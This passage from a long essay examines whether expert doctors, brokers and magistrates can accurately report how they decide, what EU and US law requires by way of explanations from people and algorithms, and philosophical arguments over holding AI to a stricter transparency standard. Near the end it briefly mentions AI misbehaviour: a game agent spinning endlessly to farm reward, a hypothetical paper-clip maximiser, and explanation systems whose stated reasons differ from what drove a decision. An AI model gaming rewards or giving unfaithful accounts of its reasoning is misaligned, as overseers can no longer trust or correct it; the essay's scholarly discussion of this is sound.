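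The explanation does not seem to be that the specialists had no stable rule to report, or that they treated paper patients differently from real ones. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, Kirwan and Currey had seven rheumatologists judge the same 50 paper patients twice, a year apart. The two sets of judgements correlated at 0.70, nearly as high as the 0.76 for repeated judgements on a single occasion. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* reports a correlation of 0.90 between assessments of paper patients and assessments of the equivalent real patients seen in person.

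An earlier study, *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues, 1983), suggests that two rheumatologists may have used simpler rules than they thought. Three clinical measures could explain over 94% of the variation in their judgements. The rules fitted to those judgements differed markedly between the two doctors, and from how each believed they were judging.

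Shared ideals can't fully explain these specialists' stated weights, because those weights varied widely too. Some doctors do much better. Harries mentions a 1985 study of antibiotic prescribing in which individual doctors described their own rules well. As with the people choosing homes, an average is little help in deciding whether to believe a particular doctor.

### Stockbrokers and magistrates

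The evidence on other professions is thinner. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors from financial reports. Both relied substantially on combinations of factors. For example, a broker might rate a company lower for heavy debt only if its earnings were falling. Then no single weight for debt would describe his method, and the weights he stated could differ from those fitted to his ratings even if he fully understood how he judged.

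In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman proposed using such methods to make investment experts' reasoning explicit. They asked readers to treat their experiment as "a methodological illustration" because both the sample and the cases judged were limited. Neither paper is a sound basis for general claims about stockbrokers' self-knowledge.

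Research on magistrates has revealed more about what predicts their decisions than about whether they know what predicts them. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami compared two models of bail decisions in two courts. One followed the ideal of due process, in which a court weighs all the relevant information. The other, a simple shortcut, predicted the decisions better. The courts seemed to be "passing the buck" by relying on what the police, the prosecution or a previous bench (the magistrates at an earlier hearing) had decided. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

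A magistrate explaining why she refused bail would probably mention the seriousness of the charge or the risk that the defendant would disappear. If Dhami's model is right, that explanation would often leave out what had influenced the decision. But this is a guess about what magistrates would say, and the model may not apply elsewhere. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) tested the same kind of shortcut on 639 case files from traffic courts and did not find it better than models that weigh several factors. Sentencing a driver is a different task from deciding on bail, so both results could be correct. Together they show that the choice of model needs testing before anyone accuses a judge of misdescribing her reasoning.

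### Recognising a rule without being able to state it

Some people who are bad at stating the weights they use in a judgment can still pick them out from a set. The best-known evidence comes from two studies by Reilly and Doherty, the second published as *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). The participants were students, not professionals, and they judged job offers and potential room-mates. In the first study, the weights they stated correlated at only about 0.20, on one measure, with the weights fitted to their judgments. Harries explains that students in both studies could still identify their own weights among those of the other participants far more often than expected by chance.

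Harries repeated the test with 32 of the family doctors she had studied, about ten months after they had made their decisions. Each doctor looked at bar charts of 12 doctors' fitted weights and chose the three most likely to be their own, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors included the right chart, and for migraine 12 of 30 did. If the doctors who didn't know their chart guessed, about 42% recognised their weights for cholesterol drugs and 20% for migraine.

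These results are compatible with poor stated weights, because a doctor has to put a number on each of 13 factors to state her weights accurately, but can recognise her chart by knowing something that sets her apart from the other doctors. In the cholesterol task, 11 of the 33 doctors were measurably less likely to prescribe for heavy smokers, three were more likely to, and for the rest smoking made no measurable difference. A doctor who knows that she hesitates to give these drugs to smokers can rule out most of the charts, even if she doesn't know how her weight on smoking compares with her weight on diabetes.

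That is real self-knowledge, and it would help someone predict her decisions. But the test may overstate what the doctors knew, because a doctor could succeed by picking the chart closest to the weights she would have stated, without knowing anything beyond them. The doctors were no better at recognising charts of their own stated ratings, with 18 of 30 succeeding for cholesterol and 12 of 30 for migraine. Those who succeeded tended to have ratings that resembled other people's. Harries suggests that doctors may have picked whatever looked like accepted practice, which would be the right answer for anyone whose own ratings resembled it.

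Recognition may have revealed knowledge that the doctors couldn't put into numbers, which would be a reason to replace rating scales with something better. But the results don't show that the doctors knew their whole rule. Those who recognised their fitted weights for cholesterol had stated their weights only slightly more accurately than those who didn't (average correlations of 0.68 and 0.63), and the difference was not significant.

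### When practice removes the steps

A medical student judging whether a patient is fit for surgery might consider the kidneys, heart and lungs one at a time. She could report each step because she has to attend to it. After twenty years, she may glance at the file and see a patient who won't do well. Harries cites research suggesting that doctors diagnosing in their own field use something like pattern recognition. If so, Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that the experienced doctor has less to report than the student.

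The psychologist Gary Klein described similar thinking in fire commanders. Recognising a fire as a familiar kind brought a workable plan to mind, which they checked by imagining how it would go. They rarely compared several plans. A commander who says "I just knew" may be describing their thinking more accurately than one who lists pros and cons.

Whether such intuitions are any good is a separate question. Kahneman and Klein tried to settle it in 2009. Kahneman's school of research was known for documenting errors of judgement, and Klein's for admiring experts. They agreed that good intuition requires an environment predictable enough for there to be something to learn, and an expert who has had the opportunity to learn it. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that expertise depends on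 immediate, accurate feedback and rarely carries over from one field to another.

A fire commander sees within minutes whether the flames are dying down, but many professionals get little feedback of this kind. A doctor who advises against surgery never finds out how the patient would have done with it, and, as Harries points out, a dissatisfied patient may go to another doctor. Courts likewise can't find out whether the defendants they keep in custody would have returned for trial.

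Even good feedback about decisions doesn't show whether the explanations for them are accurate. If the doctor's patients do well, she learns that her recommendations are sound, but not whether she based them on a patient's kidneys or birthday. She also gets constant practice at explaining herself to patients, families and colleagues, who respond to whether the explanation makes sense. So we should expect experience to make her explanations more fluent, whether or not it makes them more accurate. The studies of doctors don't test this argument directly, but it fits the finding that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no better at reporting how they chose.

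Telling professionals their own fitted weights might provide the missing feedback, but the results are mixed. Harries describes research in which people improved when they learned how the factors related to the right answer, but did not improve further when they were told their own weights. Kirwan and Currey, in *Analysis of clinical judgment helps to improve agreement*, gave three rheumatologists computer analyses of their judgements over several months, and the three came to agree more about their patients. Specialists in the field had continued to differ widely after extensive discussion, so the analyses may have shown the three something that discussion had not. With only three doctors it is hard to be sure, and people can come to agree without learning how they used to decide.

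### What professions check instead

Hospitals and courts have other ways to catch bad decisions, and most of them don't depend on an accurate account of how the decision was made. One is to require written reasons. A judge must then find reasons that fit the evidence and the law, and anyone with the file can check whether they do. If she can't find any, she may change her mind. But this checks only whether the decision can be justified. A bench that refused bail because the prosecution opposed it could still write a sound paragraph about the seriousness of the charge.

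A second opinion tests the recommendation itself by checking whether another expert would make it. This works best if the second doctor forms her view before hearing the first one's. Its value also depends on how much experts agree in general. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. III*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues asked 48 British rheumatologists to assess the progress of 50 patients described on paper. They found serious disagreements, so a patient's second opinion could depend heavily on which doctor she happened to see. Agreement can also mislead if doctors share a bias. If doctors in general are less willing to operate on people who have just turned eighty, the second doctor may repeat the first one's mistake, and both may attribute their decision to the patient's kidneys rather than age.

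An appeal court can overturn a decision, usually because the procedure was unfair, the law was wrongly applied or the reasons don't support the result. But it doesn't review the many decisions that nobody challenges, and appeals rely on the later court to think independently. Dhami's findings on bail are worrying because later benches seemed to follow the previous bench's decision, among other things. Those were repeat hearings, not appeals, but the same deference could weaken an appeal.

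Tribunals that discipline doctors come closer to asking about self-knowledge. According to Case (2025), a doctor's "insight" into past misconduct or poor performance is central to the outcome of fitness-to-practise hearings, although the legislation doesn't mention it. Case compares this to a ritual in which the doctor must fully acknowledge wrongdoing and disown her former self. A tribunal can check whether she admits what she did and whether her later conduct has changed, but it has much less evidence for checking her explanation of why she did it. A doctor who has learned what tribunals want to hear may therefore sound more insightful than one who honestly says she doesn't know why she acted as she did.

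Track records measure how someone's decisions turn out over many cases, which the other checks mostly miss. Someone else has to compile them, because some doctors who perform poorly don't seem to know how they compare with accepted practice, as Hays, Jolly and colleagues observe in *Is insight important?*. A record can also reveal patterns that nobody would admit to or even suspect. But it can't show why a doctor turned down a particular patient, and it needs a lot of cases. Olenski and colleagues needed thousands of patients to find the drop in bypass operations at the eightieth birthday, and no surgeon treats enough people of that age for such a small difference to stand out in her own record.

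## Do people and laws ask more of machines than of human deciders?

Courts rarely ask a judge to prove that her written reasons are what led her to a sentence. But defendants may want to know how an algorithm works when it influences their sentence. In 2013 Eric Loomis, an American, pleaded guilty to driving a car without its owner's consent and received six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that nobody could tell him how the algorithm had rated him because it was secret.

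In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner use his case to introduce a more general puzzle. Judges, recruiters and doctors are often as opaque as the algorithms that might replace them, but their opacity seems to worry people less. In three experiments, people demanded less transparency from human deciders than from algorithms, though the main article doesn't give the size of the difference. Most of the article is about one possible reason, that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions.

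### What happens when people try to explain

Bonezzi and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 people online, about 400 for each of three kinds of decision. Participants read about a person or an algorithm that judged a prisoner's risk of reoffending, assessed job applicants from video interviews, or looked for joint disease in scans. Half rated how well they understood the decider's process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The other half gave the same rating after explaining the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. Earlier research had found that people often think they understand how a device works until they have to explain it.

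The table gives the average ratings.

| Decider | Human, before explaining | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or algorithm | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter or algorithm | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist or algorithm | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People rated their understanding of human deciders higher than their understanding of algorithms, but most of the gap disappeared once they had to put that understanding into words. Among people who hadn't yet tried to explain anything, the gap was 1.4 to 1.8 points. Among those who had, it was 0.2 points for the judge, 0.3 for the radiologist and 0.8 for the recruiter.

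These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, not how much they knew. Someone might have a fair idea of how recruiters judge interviews and still lose confidence when asked to write it all down.

### Mistaking one's own thinking for someone else's

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people project their own reasoning onto other people. When someone wonders how a judge assesses a prisoner, she imagines how she would do it herself and mistakes that for knowledge of how the judge does it. She does this less with an algorithm because it seems less like her.

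If so, making people less sure of their own method should also make them less sure that they understand the judge. The researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess the risk of reoffending, and told others that it is very difficult. Before explaining anything, people in the "easy" group rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 in the "difficult" group. The ratings for the algorithm were almost identical, at 3.96 and 3.99. People's ratings of how well they understood their own method also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than for the algorithm (0.48).

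In another experiment, some participants first described how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. This lowered the average rating for the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25, slightly below the 3.51 for the algorithm.

Both results support projection as an explanation, but the correlation of 0.48 suggests that people may also project onto algorithms to some extent, unless some participants gave high ratings to everything. The researchers expect that other causes contribute too. Another experiment linked the illusion of understanding to greater trust in human decisions, which makes the illusion a plausible reason for demanding less transparency from people. But people can trust a decider and still want an explanation, as a patient might from a trusted doctor.

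*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) offers another reason for trusting experts. Becoming a judge takes years of competition, so people may assume that anyone who succeeds has sound judgement, however that judgement works. Young adds that a good track record could reassure people about an algorithm in the same way. Projection could also make people trust human deciders less. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone who feels drawn to applicants of her own background may expect a recruiter to be biased too, and so prefer the algorithm.

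Projection may still give people some knowledge of each other. Nisbett and Wilson's observers were good at predicting what participants would say had influenced them, but often bad at predicting what actually had. Someone who imagines herself in the judge's place may likewise guess the reasons the judge will give, and feel that she understands the decision when she hears them.

### What European law demands of machines

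Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the decision.

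Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. Recital 71, in the preamble, says that people should be able to obtain "an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the decision in a person's own case.

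In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight. But that information suggested that her credit was very good, so it is hard to see why she failed the assessment if the agency had really used that score and those weights.

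The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation had to describe faithfully how the assessment was made, so even an excellent argument for refusing her credit would not be enough if the assessment had worked in some other way. The agency also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it had told her.

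The explanation can be short. The Court said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. That doesn't describe the steps of the calculation, but whether it is true depends on how the system works, not on whether the rule is sensible.

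An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the formula and a list of scores from the year around the woman's assessment, so that she could check the explanation herself. The Court of Justice didn't require this. A company that says the information includes trade secrets or other people's data must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The woman therefore has a right to a faithful account, but she may have to rely on someone else to check it.

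Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone. Annex III lists these systems, which cover areas such as employment and education, and the trade body Leaseurope notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A person who thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain what part the AI system played and what the "main elements" of the decision were.

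The first part requires an account of how the decision was made. Whether the second does is less clear, since an organisation might answer it with a list of good reasons. Even the first part can be hard to satisfy when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a loan officer sees a low score from an AI system and turns the applicant down. To explain the score's role, the bank needs to know how much it influenced the officer, and he may not know that himself. It would be safer for the bank to say only that he saw the score before deciding, but this would tell the applicant much less.

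It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that amendments published that July postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) places Article 86 outside the postponed sections, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so in practice people may have to wait until December 2027.

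### What the law demands of people

If a phone company employee had turned the woman down on his own judgement, Article 15(1)(h) would not have entitled her to an explanation of how he decided. Many human decisions carry no duty to explain, and where a duty exists, it varies a great deal. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) describes several examples from the United States. It doesn't divide them into justifications and process accounts, but the purpose of each duty suggests the classification in the last column.

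| Human decision | What the decider must provide | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| A judge passes a criminal sentence | An explanation that lets the defendant find and challenge errors | Justification |
| A judge rules on a request for a hearing | Often little or nothing | Usually none |
| A jury decides whether to believe a witness | Nothing | None |
| An agency adopts a new policy | A public explanation | Justification |
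| An agency applies its policy to a case | If challenged, enough to show that the decision wasn't arbitrary or random | Justification |
| An employer faces evidence of intentional discrimination | A competing explanation for the decision | Process account |

The law sometimes deliberately doesn't require an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that one argument for not making juries explain their verdicts is that jurors who had to defend their decisions in public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones. Another is that challenges to jurors' reasoning would slow the courts and weaken confidence in trials. In product liability cases, an injured customer can win damages for a poor design without anyone asking how the manufacturer chose it.

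Bonezzi and colleagues write that judges have no obligation to explain how they make decisions, which seems to contradict the first row of the table. But a judge's reasons can support a sentence without revealing what led her to it, and an appeal court usually cannot find out whether she would have passed the same sentence on a defendant who looked different.

Discrimination cases are an exception because they depend on what actually led to the decision. Suppose an employer says he rejected an applicant for her weak references. The references may be weak, but if he would have overlooked them in a white applicant, his explanation is a justification and doesn't rebut the charge. American lenders must also give something close to an account of how they decided, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, people refused credit are entitled to the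 specific main reasons, and the official commentary on the rules requires these to be factors the lender actually considered.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think the law generally calls on people to describe how they reached a decision. They define an explanation as a description of how a decider got from particular inputs to a conclusion, and say it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases ended differently. On this reading, the legal demands on people and machines are much the same.

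Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) argue in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* that when courts ask why something happened, they mainly want to know whether people behaved as they should have. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, a court may ask what information she considered and what she was thinking, then compare her account with the standard for a competent doctor. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that people may make up such accounts afterwards. The court asks how the doctor reached her decision, but it can often use her answer only as a justification of that decision.

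Their reading fits medical cases better, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues' reading fits discrimination and lending better. The law therefore holds a double standard for some decisions, such as the refusal of the phone contract, where it requires a faithful account of how a machine decided but may require no explanation from a person. A double standard is harder to find in American lending, where the same duty applies to people and machines.

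### Can anyone check the answer?

Even when people and machines face the same legal question, it may be possible to check only the machine's answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest testing whether race affected an automated loan decision by changing only the applicant's race in the input and running the system again. If the result changes, race made a difference. The company doesn't have to reveal how the system works, so the test conflicts less with trade secrets. However, race can still affect decisions after it is removed from the data, because a system can infer it from other information.

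Doshi-Velez and colleagues think AI systems and people each have advantages in explaining decisions. An AI system can store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly. It also doesn't feel social pressure, so it doesn't need the protection that juries get. But its designers have to plan for explanations in advance, and it may not be able to answer if a court later asks about a factor nobody recorded. People can answer unexpected questions afterward. The researchers assume that people generate and store the information they need for this while deciding. The experiments on confabulation cast doubt on that assumption, and the researchers also warn that the explanations people give afterward are often inaccurate.

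"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" (2017) recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard as people for now, partly because higher demands might hold back useful systems. Whether it is fair to ask more of machines is a separate question from whether the law already does.

In the bypass example, European law might not entitle the patient to a faithful account of how either her doctor or the AI system decided. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions would probably not apply if the doctor considered the system's advice but made the decision herself. Article 86 of the AI Act might not apply either, because it covers systems listed in Annex III, and the Act deals with medical devices mainly through Annex I.

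## Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

It can be unreasonable to demand an explanation that nobody could give. In 2018 a British House of Lords committee said that AI systems with a substantial impact on people's lives should be able to give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of their decisions, even if this meant delaying some systems. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that doctors and judges can't meet that standard either. They support a legal right to an explanation, but they think it is a double standard to demand an account of a machine's inner workings while accepting much less from people.

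In steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. People who make important decisions are opaque too. They can't describe the processes behind their decisions, and they are often wrong about their own motives.
2. We still accept their decisions if they give good practical reasons, such as the weakness of a patient's kidneys.
3. How much transparency we demand should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
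4. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind as people.
5. So AI systems owe us reasons of that kind, and not an account of their innards.

If asking more of machines is unfair, it is unfair to people rather than to the machines. Patients and others could lose the benefit of an accurate system because of a rule that their own doctor couldn't satisfy.

Premise 1 rests partly on research on confabulation, and Zerilli and colleagues add examples from lending and law. How well an applicant is dressed may sway a loan officer in the first few seconds. A judge may settle on the outcome she thinks fair and then search the precedents for support.

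Zerilli and colleagues defend premise 3 against two objections. The first is that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that high stakes call for strict standards in both cases. The second is that nobody can fine or disgrace an algorithm. They reply that we threaten people with penalties because their motives can lead them astray, and they think machines have no such motives.

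They allowed one large exception. Stricter rules for AI would probably be reasonable if AI systems could become far more accurate and less biased than people, because there is little point in adopting a system that is no better than a person. They didn't think this exception applied to transparency, since they knew of nobody who had argued that AI systems could be more transparent than people, though others have since argued this.

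### Three ways to explain what something does

To show why practical reasons are good enough, Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain behaviour from three "stances". The physical stance explains it by physics and chemistry, the design stance by how the parts work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. Their example is Mary, who stays in on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving to buy a home. A description of what billions of her neurons were doing would be far more detailed, but it wouldn't help a friend who wondered why she hadn't come out.

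People can take the intentional stance towards machines too. A chess player can predict a computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. In the bypass example, a physical explanation of the AI system's advice would describe currents in computer chips. A design explanation would describe the network's structure, its training and the numbers stored in it. An intentional explanation would be that the system was aiming for the safest treatment and believed that the patient's kidneys made surgery dangerous.

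Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations like the last one are enough for the people a decision affects, and that more detail can get in the way. For AI systems, they suggest four styles of explanation from a 2018 paper by Binns and colleagues, who illustrate them with car insurance.

| What the driver learns | Example |
|---|---|
| How much each factor counted | Night driving raised her predicted risk of an accident, and experience lowered it |
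| How similar people fared | 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night got the cheapest price |
| What happened in a similar case | Claire, aged 38, had an accident the following year |
| What would have changed the result | She would have got the cheapest price if 10% or less of her driving had been at night |

To tell a driver how much night driving counted, or what would have got her a lower price, is to make a claim about how the system works, and that claim can be false. The Court of Justice suggested an explanation of this kind for the woman who couldn't get a phone contract. So although Zerilli and colleagues write about justifying decisions, they are partly asking for a process account, if only in outline. When Harries asked family doctors for something similar, they often got it wrong. The dispute is therefore more about how deep process accounts of machines should go than about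 whether to require them.

### Fair comparisons and tested results

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, supports premise 1 by warning against "anthropofabulation", his term for the habit of measuring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human abilities. He separates what caused a decision from whether it was correct and trustworthy, which is close to the difference between a process account and a justification. He thinks people confuse the two because they assume that someone who justifies her decision can see what caused it.

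One of his examples is a system that learned to explain a neural network's moves in Frogger, a video game about getting a frog across a busy road. Its developers recorded what human players said about their own moves and trained the system to produce similar remarks when the network made similar moves. The features mentioned in these remarks were not directly linked to what caused the network's moves. But people preferred the remarks to a readout of the network's calculated confidence, which was probably the most accurate explanation available.

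Buckner argues that people do much the same, and cites split-brain patients and choice blindness as evidence. These cases show that people can give false reasons fluently and without realising it, but not how often they do. Morris and colleagues found that people had much better self-knowledge when choosing homes and films. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out that Zerilli and colleagues go from saying that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives to denying that human decisions are any more transparent than those of machines. The evidence supports only the first claim. Buckner is more careful, and accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people.

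London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, makes an argument from medicine that depends much less on how well people know themselves. He argues that a system's tested accuracy can matter more than whether anyone can explain its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and it would have been a mistake to wait. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make diagnoses and predictions, and undervalue statistical methods. If so, patients may get worse care because their doctors prefer decisions that come with an explanation.

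However, testing requires known outcomes, and when a system advises against an operation, often nobody learns how the operation would have gone. A system can also be accurate on average and still make a systematic mistake about patients who have just turned eighty. The doctor using it has to know when to overrule it, and a faithful explanation that mentioned the patient's birthday would help her do that.

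Some defenders of AI in law would leave out the causes of a decision. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, since people's motives are hidden too. That works for deciding whether a criminal sentence is too harsh, but not for a discrimination case, where the question is what caused the decision.

### When something breaks

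Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The software that adjusted the plane's angle relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use this case against premise 2, that practical reasons are good enough. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That explanation leaves out the reliance on one sensor, which the engineers needed to fix.

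Zerilli and colleagues could reply that we would treat a person the same way. If a pilot makes a fatal mistake, investigators look into how long he had slept as well as his reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept a similar point about a patient whose neurological disorder makes her swear at strangers. We explain her swearing by the disorder, not by a wish to insult anyone. So we may want a design explanation when either a person or a machine malfunctions.

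Günther and Kasirzadeh answer that we can often get an explanation only for the machine's decision. They think we have a reason to make any decision as transparent as we reasonably can, so if we can make algorithms more transparent than people, we should. They also argue that we are more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does, because we can design the algorithm as we like. This is an objection to premise 3, that the standard should depend only on the stakes, and it seems to me their best argument. If a hospital could easily find out how a patient's eightieth birthday affects its software's decisions, and never looked, it would be at fault in a way that it wouldn't be for failing to find the same effect in a surgeon's brain.

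The Boeing case doesn't show that such explanations are available for neural networks, though. Engineers wrote the rules for the plane's software, whereas a network develops its own during training. Günther and Kasirzadeh also accept that transparency isn't always worth it, for example if it means giving up a powerful system that could lead to a breakthrough.

Their other argument is against premise 4, that AI systems can give the same kinds of reasons as people. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures and relies on a quantity such as

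$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5},$$

where each $x$ stands for the colour of a pixel. The network may nearly always be right, but no belief that we could put into words corresponds to this quantity. It might be true that the network would have detected a dog if pixel 2 had been blue, but that may tell us nothing about the next picture. Dennett allows an explanation by beliefs and desires only if it helps to predict behaviour, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that there isn't one here.

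They say we then have to fall back on design explanations. But a design explanation won't help a patient much if nobody knows what the quantity in it means. The example may be a better argument for keeping such systems away from important decisions, or for relying on London's tests, than for demanding a deeper explanation.

Dennett's condition also poses a problem for Zerilli and colleagues. If a doctor says that she decides based on the kidneys, but the birthday predicts her decisions better, then her stated reason is a poor explanation by Dennett's standard. Zerilli and colleagues use confabulation to show that people are opaque, and Dennett to show that people's reasons are good enough, but the more people confabulate, the fewer of their reasons will meet his condition.

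### Do people live up to their reasons?

Peters disputes premise 1, that people are just as opaque. He argues that people who give a reason also commit themselves to acting on it. Suppose a recruiter says she turned someone down for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. So even if experience played no part in her first decision, she has an incentive to consider it in the next one. Philosophers call this "mindshaping".

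He finds support in later studies of choice blindness. When people chose again between the same two faces, they kept picking the one they had mistakenly defended. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, some people received false feedback about their political opinions. Many accepted it, and their opinions could stay changed for a week, especially if they had given reasons for the false answer.

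Peters contrasts this with a pair of programs, one that makes decisions and another that explains them. Suppose the first predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the second reports that the first used age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation can't change how the first program works, so it will stay wrong until a person corrects it. A person who gave the same false explanation would feel some pressure to start using age.

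Even if Peters is right, mindshaping doesn't make the original account faithful, as he accepts. The recruiter didn't reject the first applicant for lack of experience, and this matters if the applicant sues her. Her promise to pay attention to experience also doesn't stop something else from influencing her. But mindshaping can help us predict what she will do next.

The evidence for that improvement is also limited. In these studies people stuck to a choice or an opinion, which is different from sticking to a reason. A man who says he chose a woman for her dark hair may pick her again without preferring dark hair in general. Peters argues that people must usually live up to their reasons, because otherwise we would hear more complaints about inconsistency. But most patients see only one decision, so they can't notice an inconsistency. The family doctors in Harries's study had presumably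 spent years explaining their prescriptions, yet they still overstated how many factors they used. If giving reasons reliably made people follow those reasons, we would expect the factors the doctors cited to match the ones they used more closely.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, also think that giving reasons affects the person who gives them, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that in law, a duty to give reasons makes people decide more slowly and carefully, and steers them away from decisions they couldn't defend. An explanation from a machine has little of this effect but can still persuade people to accept the decision, which makes it risky. So even if Peters is right about the difference between people and machines, it doesn't follow that we should demand more explanations from machines, and we might do better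 to ask for something else.

### Are language models different?

The systems Peters describes separate the decision from the explanation. A language model produces both, and what it has written affects what it writes next. If the AI system in the bypass example writes that weak kidneys rule out surgery, that sentence can affect what it says about a second patient in the same conversation. The reasons in a chain of thought can also influence the decision they are supposed to explain. Peters's claim that explanations have no effect on the system that decides is therefore not true of language models in general.

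But this influence normally ends with the conversation. A doctor who tells one patient's family that weak kidneys rule out surgery can remember saying so when she sees the next patient. A model starting a new conversation has no record of what it wrote in the last one, unless its developers have given it some form of memory or trained it on the earlier text. Even within one conversation, a model can be influenced by a reason without treating it as a standard to meet. It might repeat an earlier mistake simply because the mistake is in the text it is processing.

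Developers could try to close this gap by training a model to decide in line with the reasons it gives, and checking over thousands of separate conversations whether it does. People and language models would then differ in degree, and researchers could measure how closely the decisions of each follow their stated reasons. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

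Peters's second argument is about where intuitions come from. A doctor's snap judgement may be opaque now but have grown out of rules that she once learned and thought about. Peters thinks that machine learning largely lacks this background, since systems find their own correlations in data. This too is less true of language models, which learn partly from textbooks and guidelines that doctors wrote. We can't be sure that either the doctor or the model retained the good rules. Peters admits that experts can absorb prejudices in the same way, and so can a model.

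### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, that isn't enough. We accept practical reasons from people, he says, because the hidden processes behind them are stable, similar from one person to the next, and reasonably safe. AI systems change quickly and vary much more in their design, data and goals. So accepting reasons from people doesn't show that we should accept the same reasons from a machine.

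His most dramatic example is an AI system that follows its instructions in some strange way and turns the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would do this, however opaque her reasoning was. He also has a more everyday worry that AI systems will discriminate in ways nobody is looking for. A plausible justification would make either problem worse by hiding it.

Hill thinks he is holding people and AI systems to the same standard, though it is easier for people to meet. If new kinds of people appeared who were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, and who might not care about us, he thinks we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either.

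Machines already do odd things on a small scale. Buckner mentions a boat in a video game that spun endlessly because this earned it rewards. He replies that people do the same, citing Fallout 4 players who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues for small gains in experience points. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the boat shows a lack of intelligence, but it is less of an answer to Hill, because the players' motives are easy to understand.

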